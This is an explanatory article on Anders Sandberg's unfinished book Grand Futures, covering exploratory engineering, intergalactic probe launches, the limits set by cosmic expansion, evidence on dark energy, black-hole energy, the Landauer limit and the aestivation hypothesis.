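# Grand Futures: Anders Sandberg's unfinished book on the physical limits of civilization

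## What the book is about and how it reasons

*Grand Futures* is an unfinished book by the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg about what a civilization could achieve if it survived and were limited only by the laws of physics. Sandberg began planning it in 2016. He asks how far such a civilization could spread, how long it could last, how much energy it could collect and what it could do with it all. He also uses "grand futures", in lower case, to mean very large and long-lasting futures.

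Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm University, but he did much of his work among philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI, which has since closed, studied humanity's long-term prospects. Much of its work concerned existential risk, the danger that a catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Its researchers studied this risk in general, as well as biosecurity and AI safety. According to *Dr Anders Sandberg*, a University of Oxford staff profile, his own research centres on estimating what future technologies could do and on how to reason about the long term. He has also calculated what would happen if blueberries replaced the entire Earth. He now works at the Mimir Center, part of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to unNatural Selection's podcast episode *Neurotech*.

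Sandberg got the idea for the book in a hailstorm on the Dutch coast in November 2016, as he recalled in a long interview in the summer of 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He was there to give a talk at a leadership school's meeting. The day's theme was "What's your vision?", and the participants took silent walks along the beach to think about theirs. On the beach he realised that he could either keep spreading his research on many subjects across separate papers or pull it together into one picture. He sketched some chapters that afternoon. He later showed the outline to friends, who told him to cut the first third, on how to solve all the world's problems, because they thought it was a separate book that he was never going to write.

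He took the advice and made the cut, so the book starts from the assumption that humanity has dealt with its present dangers. Sandberg asks what would then be possible, and every large number in the book is implicitly conditional on our getting that far.

### The subjects

No full text of the book appears to be public, so this account is a reconstruction based on Sandberg's interviews, talks and blog posts. The draft had reached about 1,400 pages by 2023.

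Sandberg's list of questions for 80,000 Hours starts with how rich people could become and how sustainably they could live on Earth, then moves to whether they could settle the solar system, the galaxy and the universe beyond it. He then asks what people can make matter do, how much energy and entropy there is (entropy is roughly disorder, which limits how much of the energy anyone can use), and how much computation all this would allow. He leaves the question of what "good" and "grand" mean until relatively late. He has also written about alien intelligence, war between distant civilizations, faster-than-light travel and the effect of AI on the pace of science. He would like science fiction authors to be able to look up the performance of a space drive in a table in chapter 20.

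He listed the questions in that order, but the chapters may run differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that one of the first chapters is about how much material wealth is possible. Its subject is post-scarcity, a condition in which most goods and services cost almost nothing. He had expected a straightforward chapter about the physical limits of manufacturing and energy, but it became unwieldy. Once machines can make any object cheaply, wealth comes to mean services, and good enough AI could make those cheap too. But better manufacturing can't give more than one villa the best view over Lake Como, or make more than one guest the coolest person at the party. Some of the first limits in the book are therefore social, though the book is mostly about physics.

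In another big chapter, Sandberg lists ways physics could be wrong and considers how much each would change his conclusions. A small error in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would change little, because black holes would still exist and behave much as expected. He worries more about the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, because many of his estimates depend on it. Faster-than-light travel would change nearly all his conclusions. It would make time travel possible, and a computer could then send its answer back to the moment it started work. He doubts that the universe is like that, but he has not ruled it out. He admits that the list could go on forever, since physics could be wrong in infinitely many ways.

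### Exploratory engineering

Sandberg uses exploratory engineering to reason about what people might be able to build in a billion years. This means showing that something could be built under known physics, regardless of its cost or whether anyone can build it yet. He explained the method in *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

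An exploratory engineer starts from the materials that could exist under well-understood physics, whereas an ordinary engineer looks for a design that fits a commission, a budget and a catalogue of materials. The exploratory engineer then sketches a device, which may be as large as a planet, and works out its details to a chosen level. Where a quantity is uncertain, the engineer adds a safety factor so that the design still works if the true figure is worse than the estimate. The method ignores budget and elegance. Sandberg expects real future engineers to laugh at his contraptions, but if the calculations are correct, something like them can exist.

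This is why aluminium foil appears so often in the book. To move a star, Sandberg imagines putting a vast array of reflecting foil on one side of it, so that most of the star's light leaves in one direction and pushes the star very gently in the other. He told 80,000 Hours that this is neither the best nor the most plausible method. He uses it because it is easy to calculate and needs no impressive engine.

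The same calculations can also rule out a design. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, and the collectors have to get rid of their waste heat. Sandberg calculated that one scheme for carrying the heat to larger radiators further out would need 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen. The solar system has no such supply, so he gave up on that version. He also uses physics to set limits without designing anything. For example, the known strength of chemical bonds limits how hard an impact any shield of ordinary matter can take, and therefore how fast a spacecraft behind it can safely fly through dust.

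Sandberg's favourite precedent is a design for a moon ship. As he tells it, members of the British Interplanetary Society, a club of spaceflight enthusiasts, worked out in the late 1930s how to send a person to the moon and back with the solid-fuel rockets of the day. They revised the design after the Second World War, because the V-2 missile had shown what liquid fuel could do. The Apollo spacecraft looked quite different from either version. The society had correctly judged that the trip was possible without foreseeing the vehicle, which is the kind of success the method is meant to produce.

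The moon ship is also a precedent chosen with hindsight, since people remember it because somebody later went to the moon. Sandberg's other main example, *Nanosystems*, by the American engineer Eric Drexler, is a harder test. In that book, from the early 1990s, Drexler argued that machines with atomically precise parts, such as diamond gears, are physically possible and would transform manufacturing. He chose diamond because he could calculate its behaviour, which is also why Sandberg chooses foil. Proteins might have been an easier route to real devices, but they were much harder to simulate. The book inspired many people, but by Sandberg's account materials scientists then took over the field and steered it away from engineering and towards science. Three decades later, Sandberg was still describing Drexler's gears as things that somebody might somehow make.

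Whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain and running it as software, shows a limit of the method. At a workshop Sandberg held in Oxford in 2008, neuroscientists said that nobody could store that much data, and three computer scientists loudly objected that it could be compressed. Storage therefore looked solvable, but nobody knew how to get from images of sliced brain tissue to a running model, because they couldn't read the neurons' properties from the images. With that step unexplained, emulation is still a research programme, and Sandberg says he has no exploratory-engineering proof for it.

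Even a complete design shows only that something is possible. It doesn't show how likely it is, because that depends on what future people want and whether they can work together for long enough. Concern about whether they can led Sandberg to begin a separate study of how long civilizations last. A design also doesn't show when something will happen. In the 1990s, Sandberg and other transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings, tried to predict the order in which the major technologies would arrive, and he says they got it totally wrong. They expected nanotechnology to come soon and open up space. Instead, nanotechnology stalled, rockets became cheaper without it, and the sudden progress of neural networks from 2012 surprised them.

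### Does any of it matter now?

A listener to 80,000 Hours asked whether this was mostly a fun exercise, relevant perhaps to people in a million years' time. Sandberg took the question seriously, and in answering it he also explained what the book is for.

Sandberg began the book out of hope. Journalists used to ask how he slept at night when he and his colleagues at FHI spent their days studying catastrophes. He told Hear This Idea that he slept well and that the researchers were optimists. They put humanity's chance of making it at about 90% and worked hard on the other 10%, but nobody was writing about the 90%. Sandberg thinks people need to believe in a good future before they will work to save it, and that a very large future is a very good reason to do that work. *Anders Sandberg Post Scarcity Civilizations Cognitive Enhancement*, the Foresight Institute's announcement for a talk drawn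 from the book, adds that a look at what lies just past present problems might inspire people to work harder on solving them.

This is a decent argument for describing big futures, but a weaker one for calculating them precisely. One of the Hear This Idea hosts asked at what point a bigger number stops guiding action, and Sandberg largely conceded the point. He said that if he announced a future with 10¹⁰⁰ people and then corrected it to 10⁹⁰, most of his audience would be fine with that, although the second figure is ten billion times smaller. He suspects that value may level off as numbers grow, and he acknowledges that physics can't settle the matter.

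The case for preventing extinction also does not depend on a grand future. In the autumn of 2017 Sandberg chaired a research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg. In notes he posted shortly before his blog entry *Arguing against killer robot janissaries*, he recorded that participants had challenged the assumption that more people and more of everything is better. They also saw that someone who wants only a modest future still has reason to prevent extinction.

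Sandberg admits that the appeal to hope also has a problem, because his book has no individual people in it and readers find it hard to care about an empty galaxy. He can describe the limits within which an ordinary posthuman might live, but not her daily life. He has talked of writing a popular version to address this problem.

His second reply concerns resources that are running out. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen useful as fusion fuel, mostly dates from the Big Bang and is gradually being used up. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as space expands. Sandberg calls these ticking clocks but grants that they tick very slowly. A faster one would matter more in practice, but he did not name any in that interview, so the listener's doubt on this point remains.

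Sandberg's advice about agreements is stronger. Once settlers have spread across many galaxies, a message from one side to the other takes about a billion years. If one group strikes a bargain with aliens, the others will learn of it far too late to avoid striking an incompatible one. Anyone who wants common rules therefore has to settle them before the ships leave. The same goes for very long contracts, such as a promise to wake a sleeper in a trillion years. The forum announcement *New 3 hour podcast with Anders Sandberg about Grand Futures* also lists a discussion of whether humanity should hold off expanding until it has solved ethics. Nobody needs such rules next year, but the advice to settle them early follows from studying the far future, and few people would have reached it otherwise, whereas "avoid extinction" and "get better at coordinating" were good ideas already.

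### Eight good futures and the trades between them

What people should do with the universe depends on what they want from it. Sandberg took this up in an undated blog post, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, written between the end of 2017 and 2019, most likely in 2018. He wrote there that he had been working on the book for about a year, which would mean late 2017 if he was counting from the beach and 2018 if he was counting from the first chapter, which he thinks he wrote in 2017. The post does not appear in a run of his entries from the autumn of 2017, and it sits directly below *A small step for machinekind?*, which he wrote in 2019 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first moon landing.

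In the post he describes eight kinds of good future. They can overlap, and he has no doubt that he missed some.

| Future | What humanity does |
|---|---|
| Survival | Lasts as long as it can, in some form |
| Modest futures | Lives idyllic lives with good social relations, perhaps with near-perfect justice, and does nothing very strange |
| Gardening | Keeps Earth's biosphere alive, for instance by shielding it from a brightening sun, and may spread life elsewhere |
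| Happiness | Finds extreme states of bliss, at home or in minds spread far and wide |
| Abolishing suffering | Cures suffering without losing good states, for itself or for every being that suffers |
| Posthumanity | Turns itself into new forms, with ways of living closed to humans now |
| Deep thought | Develops minds that take science, philosophy and culture far past anything people can now conceive |
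| Creativity | Makes new things and changes the world for its own sake |

These goals require very different amounts of the universe. People with modest aims hardly need to leave home. Gardeners might build enormous structures to protect the biosphere and still settle nowhere else. Those who want the most happiness may race to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged only to produce pleasure, while those who want the deepest thought may drag galaxies together. Sandberg and Ćirković explain this difference in an older entry on the blog about alien civilizations. Happy minds don't have to talk to each other for their happiness to count, so they can drift apart forever without harm. A civilization working on one great philosophy has to keep all its parts in touch, so it gains nothing from settling places that the expansion of space will carry out of reach.

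Because the goals differ so much, their supporters can bargain. In a moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care about less. Sandberg proposes two such trades. People who prefer to stay at home could keep Earth as an idyllic world while the expansionists take the rest. Groups that want results soon could have the universe while the stars still shine, then leave it to more patient groups during the cold era that follows, trillions of years from now.

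Sandberg gave 80,000 Hours a small existing example of the first of these. The Amish live in a deliberately humble society inside the United States, one of the least humble societies imaginable, and American law protects them. The stay-at-homes might still object to giant structures crossing their night sky, and the deal would have to cover that. The trade across time looks shakier because one side collects first and the other waits trillions of years for its share. Sandberg doesn't explain in the post what would stop the first side from using everything up.

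Some people could not accept either trade. Someone who wants to abolish suffering everywhere would gain little from a promise to confine it to other people's galaxies, and Sandberg has imagined a civilization with that goal trying to strip its neighbours of resources for this reason. He told Laurenson (2020), in *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, that he himself wants a future like a coral reef, crowded with different creatures, some of them nasty. He doesn't think anyone can remove all the suffering from such a future, but he thinks it is worth having anyway.

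## How far civilization could spread and how long it could last

The expansionists in Sandberg's trades would need a way to reach other galaxies, and he had helped work one out before he began the book. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, colleagues at FHI, asked in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) what it would take to send machines to every galaxy that humanity could ever reach. They concluded that the launch would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

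The two wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe so large and old. If crossing between galaxies is easy, visitors could have come from millions of galaxies besides our own, which makes their absence harder to explain. The paper is therefore a piece of exploratory engineering. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they know how to do.

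### A launch from one star

The plan begins with a self-replicating machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself, and much else, from what it finds there, so there is no need to send a fleet. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a cautious 1980 design, as an upper limit. For a smaller figure they looked at living things. An acorn can weigh a gram, and it uses sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. They settled on 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. Memory would take up little of that, since by one estimate a gram of DNA could store more than a third of all the data humanity then had. Nobody has designed a 30-gram replicator, and the figure is a judgement about what ought to be possible.

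Power comes from a Dyson sphere built out of Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the electricity to mine rock and launch it into orbit. There it is made into solar collectors, which beam power back to the mine so that it grows faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under those assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four. Because the growth is exponential, worse assumptions delay the outcome without changing it much.

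The collectors then power fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate a probe with a long row of electromagnets. A rocket would waste most of its energy accelerating its own fuel. The probes fly straight to their target galaxies instead of travelling from star to star, because a longer trip through empty space adds only travel time and a greater risk of hitting something.

That risk is serious. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive anything smaller and that it could fold itself down to a cross-section of one square centimetre. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then

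R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies this gives about 31, which they rounded up to 40. Slower probes need only a pair for each galaxy.

The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many grains would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg warned that this much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. Their formula is less pessimistic, since 31 probes would still be enough at a tenth of the distance. Sandberg later told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how much gravel is out there. Astronomers can see fine dust because it blocks starlight, but larger grains have little surface for their mass and are very hard to detect.

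A probe also has to stop, and for that it carries a rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed as

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where u is the effective speed of the exhaust and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The mass needed therefore climbs steeply with speed. A fission rocket that brakes a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs 31 tonnes, but from 99% it would weigh more than Jupiter. Faster probes need better fuel.

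| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of probe | Probes per galaxy | Furthest reach, in today's distance | Galaxies reached | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

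The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case, which requires the most energy of the three. With the 500-tonne replicator, the same launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's full output, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. They assumed that a fission rocket extracts 90% of the theoretical energy in its fuel. At 50%, the 31 tonnes would become about 3,400. But they also left out magnetic sails, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field and need hardly any fuel. It may be harder to build a machine that still works after billions of years in the cold. Sandberg calls such reliability a fascinating challenge, and says engineers rarely aim for it now because replacing things is cheaper.

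After landing, the replicator builds its own Dyson sphere and sends slower probes to nearby stars. Two or three generations of copies are enough to reach nearly every star within range.

### Why expansion sets a limit

The four billion galaxies within reach are only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. The rest are out of reach because space is expanding and dark energy is accelerating the expansion, so a probe sent towards one of them would never arrive.

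The simplest version of the calculation treats the expansion as exponential, with every large distance growing by the same fraction H each year. After a time t, space has stretched by a factor of e^(Ht). A probe that moves at speed v past the galaxies around it covers v·dt in a short time dt, but that stretch of space was smaller at launch by the same factor. In today's distance, the probe has gained only v·e^(−Ht)·dt. Adding up these shrinking steps over all future time gives a finite total:

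d = v/H

Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the long-run expansion rate of the universe, H, at about 59 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), if dark energy is constant. A probe near light speed could then reach places that are now at most about 17 billion light years away, and one at half light speed could reach places a little over 8 billion light years away.

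This leaves out two things. Matter still slows the expansion somewhat, so H is about 70 today and has yet to fall to 59. Allowing for that brings the light-speed figure down to about 16 billion. The second omission matters much more for slow probes. Holding a speed relative to local space takes an engine, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast. A coasting probe keeps entering regions whose galaxies are already receding in the direction of its flight, so it moves past them more and more slowly. If it starts at a fraction β of light speed, its reach in the exponential case is

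d = (c/H) · (1 − √(1 − β²))/β

which gives 4.4 billion light years at half light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg, who included matter and solved the equations numerically, got 4.0 billion. Coasting has one advantage, which is that expansion does some of the braking. A probe with a very distant target could arrive with so little speed left that it hardly needs a rocket.

In the exponential model, each year of delay shrinks the reachable distance by about six parts in a hundred billion. The fastest probes can reach roughly three fewer bright galaxies for every four years of delay. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?* Sandberg says humanity has 100 billion years to set out for remote galaxies. After a delay that long, only places now less than about 40 million light years away would still be reachable in the model.

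All these counts also assume that nobody else is using the galaxies. By the same equations, civilizations in 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us at half light speed if they had set out two billion years ago. Their apparent absence may mean that intelligent life is extremely rare, or that some step in the plan fails for everyone who tries it. Sandberg is fond of another explanation, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "grabby aliens". Expanding civilizations prevent new ones from arising in the space they fill, so a young civilization always finds itself somewhere they haven't yet reached. On that view, humanity might start to notice its neighbours in about a billion years, and would have to share the reachable universe with them.

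### How many people, and for how long

In the blog post, Sandberg estimates minimum populations of 10 trillion for the solar system, 10²⁹ for the Milky Way and 10³⁸ for a civilization spread across many galaxies, but he doesn't show his calculations. The increase from the Milky Way to many galaxies is a factor of a billion, which fits the number of galaxies that his fast probes reach. The increase from the solar system to the Milky Way is harder to follow, because 10²⁹ people shared among the galaxy's 250 billion or so stars would be about 40,000 times as many per star as the solar system's 10 trillion. The solar system figure is probably very cautious, since he adds that the true number is likely many orders of magnitude higher.

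He also gives a ladder of lifetimes, in which each rung depends on a longer-lasting home or source of energy.

| What humanity relies on | How long it could last |
|---|---|
| The usual luck of a mammal species | About a million years |
| Earth's biosphere | About a billion years |
| The solar system | About 5 billion years |
| Starlight, here or in other galaxies | Trillions of years |
| Artificial energy sources | Until protons decay, somewhere beyond 10³² years |

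In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said the age of stars would last 10 to 100 trillion years and put proton decay beyond 10³⁶ years. Both proton figures are lower bounds, so they don't conflict. Some theories predict that protons eventually break down, which would end ordinary matter, but nobody has observed this.

Long before that, at around 10²⁰ years, the galaxy breaks up. Stars occasionally pass close to each other and exchange energy, so that one flies off into intergalactic space and the other sinks towards the central black hole. Sandberg thinks a patient civilization could prevent this by steering stars into better orbits with his foil mirrors.

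Even if protons last forever, ordinary objects may not. Sandberg came across the argument for this through the mathematical physicist John Baez. In anything warmer than absolute zero the atoms jiggle, and very rarely one of them picks up enough energy to break free. In a closed box it would eventually return, but in a universe that expands forever it almost certainly never will. Given unlimited time, every rock and planet evaporates, and finally atoms lose their electrons too.

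The argument needs a temperature that never falls to zero, and constant dark energy provides one. An accelerating universe has a horizon beyond which nothing can reach us, and by the standard theory that horizon gives off faint radiation with a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, the wait for a single atom to leave a solid is roughly 10 to the power of 10³⁴ years. If protons decay, the solid would be gone long before then.

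Civilizations may end for reasons other than physical limits, though. Sandberg fitted survival curves to data on how long past civilizations lasted and found that exponential decay fitted best, so an old civilization is no more likely to collapse in the next century than a young one. He concludes that civilizations end because of bad luck rather than aging. He admits that the data may miss societies that collapsed too early to be counted as civilizations.

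A constant risk of failure is fatal over these timescales. After ten half-lives, only about one civilization in a thousand is left, and a billion years would contain many half-lives. Sandberg's remedy is to have several civilizations far enough apart that the survivors can resettle the space of any that fail. On this account, civilization can reach the upper rungs of the ladder only by spreading out.

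### War and agreement at a distance

Separate civilizations might also attack each other. Sandberg expects distance to protect them, though not at every scale. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris threaten all of it. A missile takes months to reach Mars, which gives its target time to move. If people later master travel between the stars, single solar systems may become easy to attack again. Sandberg sees the universe as peaceful on the largest scale, because distant regions move apart so fast that one side couldn't even tell its allies that a war had started. He argues that this separation would also keep vacuum decay from reaching everything. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would destroy whatever it reached.

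Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Sandberg for 80,000 Hours, presented the opposing case, which he had read in a piece by the writer Gwern. An attacker can prepare in secret and then launch an object at a planet at close to light speed. The defenders would have almost no warning, because the object arrives just after the light that would reveal it. Some authors conclude that humanity must never leave Earth, since settlers who fear such a strike would have a reason to strike first.

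Sandberg replied that the attacker has to know where to aim. A planet's position is easy to predict years ahead, but a space habitat adjusts its orbit from time to time, and a projectile may miss if the habitat is 100 metres from where the attacker expected. A spacecraft that manoeuvres at random is even harder to hit. He reached the same conclusion about the largest weapon he could think of, a Dyson sphere covered in lasers that act together as one beam. It could boil away a planet many light years off, but its crew would see a ship only where it was years ago. If the ship is ten light years away, its light takes ten years to reach the crew, and the beam takes another ten to reach the ship. In those twenty years, a ship accelerating at a millionth of Earth's gravity could move about 13 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

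Dodging is a good defense for people who live in ships. It does little for the stay-at-homes and gardeners, whose planet can't move out of the way, or for a Dyson sphere, which has to stay around its star. Wiblin suggested that sensors might spot a projectile early enough for a laser to nudge it off course. Sandberg grants that a spy could help a missile find its target, and he hasn't worked out what the ultimate missile would be. In general, the less an attacker knows, the more energy the attack needs. He therefore worries less about explosions than about computer viruses and very clever ideas, which need a lot of information and hardly any energy.

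Distance also makes agreements harder to enforce. Armstrong and Sandberg pointed out that a dissenting group could launch a few fast probes towards the edge of the reachable universe, and by the time the majority noticed, nobody could catch them. To prevent this, the majority would have to reach most galaxies first and station "police probes" there, even if it had no other use for those galaxies. Rival civilizations could likewise claim galaxies only to keep them from each other. Because expansion takes few resources, this could lead to a race that none of them wanted.

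Under the launch plan, at most two or three generations of probes would separate the home civilization from its furthest colony, so the civilization's rules would have few chances to change on the way. They could still change after arrival, when the colonies have billions of years to themselves.

### If dark energy fades

Much of this depends on dark energy staying constant, and since 2024 astronomers have found growing reason to doubt that it does. If it fades, matter will again control the expansion, which will keep slowing down. In Lahav and Shah's illustrative model, this happens in about 6 billion years. The steps in the earlier sum would no longer shrink fast enough to give a finite total, so a probe that held its speed could reach any galaxy if it flew for long enough. A coasting probe would still lose speed, but its descendants could stop, refuel and continue. Civilizations would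 have much less reason to hurry. The horizon's faint heat would also disappear, so the evaporation argument would fail in its simple form. Sandberg's argument for peace at the largest scales would look weaker too, because distant civilizations could always reach each other eventually.

The main evidence that dark energy may be changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies with a preferred spacing, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how space has expanded. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is always −1 if dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the DESI team combined three years of data with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow. A changing w fitted the data better than a constant one, at a significance of 3.1 sigma.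 Physicists normally claim a discovery at 5 sigma, where chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a million. Adding data on exploding stars gave a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

The highest figure fell after astronomers improved their treatment of the exploding stars, and Lahav and Shah now put the combined evidence at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma. They translate the lower figure into odds of about five to one for changing dark energy, which they consider interesting but not strong enough to justify a large bet. Neutrinos add some support, because with constant dark energy the cosmological data require the three kinds of neutrino to have a smaller total mass than laboratory experiments allow. Changing dark energy removes that conflict. However, in the best fit, dark energy grows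 denser before it fades, which the simplest theories forbid. Lahav and Shah conclude that the case for changing dark energy is "Not Proven".

Data from a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey in Chile, also suggest that dark energy may be changing. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) found a 2.2 sigma preference for change in the survey's full six years of data, and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the afterglow. Without the exploding stars, whose calibration had caused the trouble, the preference was 2.6 sigma. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 such explosions also points to change. By November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) said the Dark Energy Survey's final results did not quite fit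 the standard theory.

Cosmologists still disagree about whether dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks the team has misinterpreted its data, and he is more confident of this than the team is that its result is not a fluke. The expansion of the universe could still be accelerating under either view, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that it is.

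Even if dark energy is changing, its future remains a guess. Lahav and Shah's model takes a straight-line formula, chosen to summarise the past, and extends it far beyond the data. Schilling raises the possibility that gravity eventually overcomes the expansion and the universe collapses, which could put the upper rungs of Sandberg's ladder out of reach. Lahav and Shah reply that the data don't favour any model in which this happens. They expect the Rubin Observatory in Chile to help observe about a hundred times as many exploding stars as astronomers have so far. If the measured values stay where they are, three years of its observations would probably be enough to reach 5 sigma.

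## How much energy, computation and value the future could hold

Waste heat would limit what people can do on Earth long before the expansion of space limits anyone's plans. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat would warm the planet by about one degree, even if the energy source had no other effect on the environment.

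If humanity used a hundred times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about one degree. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, so a hundredfold rise would bring it to 4 watts. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and has to radiate the same amount back into space. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so to shed an extra 4 watts, the temperature at which the planet radiates has to rise by about 0.4%. That temperature is about 255 degrees above absolute zero, so the rise is about one degree.

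Sandberg's estimate of one degree of warming is low because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about as much heat, 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to cause about three degrees of warming in the long run. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would release this much heat in about 155 years. Sandberg expects the largest data centres to move into orbit eventually, although cooling is harder there because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it.

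People could become very rich within that limit, but the best places and high status would stay scarce. The attention that status depends on would also stay scarce, since each person has only so many hours of it to give. Sandberg distinguishes dominance, which people get by bullying, from prestige, which they get by being good at something. He has considered whether medicine could remove the craving for status, but doubts that many people would want this, since in one survey only 9% would have taken a pill to make themselves kinder. Cheap services would also cause new trouble, because anyone with a grudge could afford endless AI lawyers and everyone else would need some for defence.

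### Energy from black holes

Away from Earth, a civilization's energy supply depends on how much of its fuel's mass it can convert into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7%. A star like the Sun fuses only the hydrogen near its core, so it turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life, according to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*.

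Sandberg's favourite alternative is to drop things into black holes. Matter falling towards a black hole forms a disc around it. Friction makes the disc glow and slowly spiral inwards, and a very large Dyson sphere could collect the radiation. Any matter can serve as fuel, including burnt-out stars. The yield depends on how close the matter gets before it plunges in, because any energy it hasn't radiated by then is lost. For a black hole that doesn't spin, the yield is about 6% of the mass. Around a spinning one the disc reaches further in, and the theoretical maximum is 1 − 1/√3, or about 42%. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the yield is "almost up to 40%". A black hole fed by an ordinary disc would spin a little below the maximum, which reduces the yield to about 30%. That is still several hundred times what the same matter would give off as a star.

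A spinning black hole also stores energy in its rotation. If a light wave passes close by in the right way, the hole swallows part of it, but the rest comes out stronger than the original wave, by at most about 4.4% per pass. A mirror all the way round the hole keeps sending the light back, and after 100 passes at that rate it is more than 70 times as strong. In this "black hole bomb", the light grows stronger until it bursts the mirror, unless someone lets it out in time. Sandberg doubts that any normal material could hold it in. He suggests that astronomers look near large black holes for the spectrum of hot tungsten, which would be a sign that somebody was using one as a power plant.

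### Counting computations

Sandberg and his co-authors use computation as a rough common measure of what a civilization can do with its energy, since happiness, knowledge and deliberate action all involve processing information. The cost comes from erasing information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. Total entropy can't fall, so at least k ln 2 of entropy has to go somewhere else, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Putting that much entropy into surroundings at temperature T means giving them kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit. With an amount of energy E, a civilization can therefore erase at most

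N = E/(kT ln 2)

bits. Converting the whole Sun into energy would give 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. The Big Bang's afterglow keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so each erasure now costs at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, and N is about 10⁷⁰.

The afterglow cools as space expands. After a little over a trillion years it will be fainter than the radiation from the cosmic horizon, which sets a minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate this minimum as 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin using today's expansion rate, and the slower long-run rate gives a slightly lower figure. At that temperature, the energy in the Sun's mass would be enough for about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures, 10³⁰ times as many as at today's temperature. A black hole would convert less than half of that mass to usable energy, but this loss is tiny compared with the gain from waiting.

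N counts erasures, though, and a computer can do a lot without erasing anything. It can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. In principle, such reversible computing uses energy only to set up memory and record answers. But stray heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and a computer that corrects the error eventually has to erase the record of it. So N limits how many errors a civilization can correct, rather than how much it can compute per joule, and a civilization with finite energy will eventually be unable to correct any more.

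### Sleeping until the universe is cold

If the same amount of energy can do 10³⁰ times as much computation later, a patient civilization might collect its resources and then wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed this "aestivation hypothesis" as an answer to the Fermi paradox. They named it after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. Old civilizations may already control much of the universe but be asleep. The hypothesis requires that they matured long before humanity, can coordinate and hold their territory, and leave few visible traces.

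The gain would be so large that the Earth's mass alone, used at the floor temperature, could power more erasures than the whole observable universe could today. Sleepers could leave the stars burning, since starlight wastes little mass. But they would have reason to stop heavy stars from collapsing into black holes, which lock matter away, and perhaps to keep gas from escaping galaxies. Astronomers could test the hypothesis by checking whether something is suppressing these processes.

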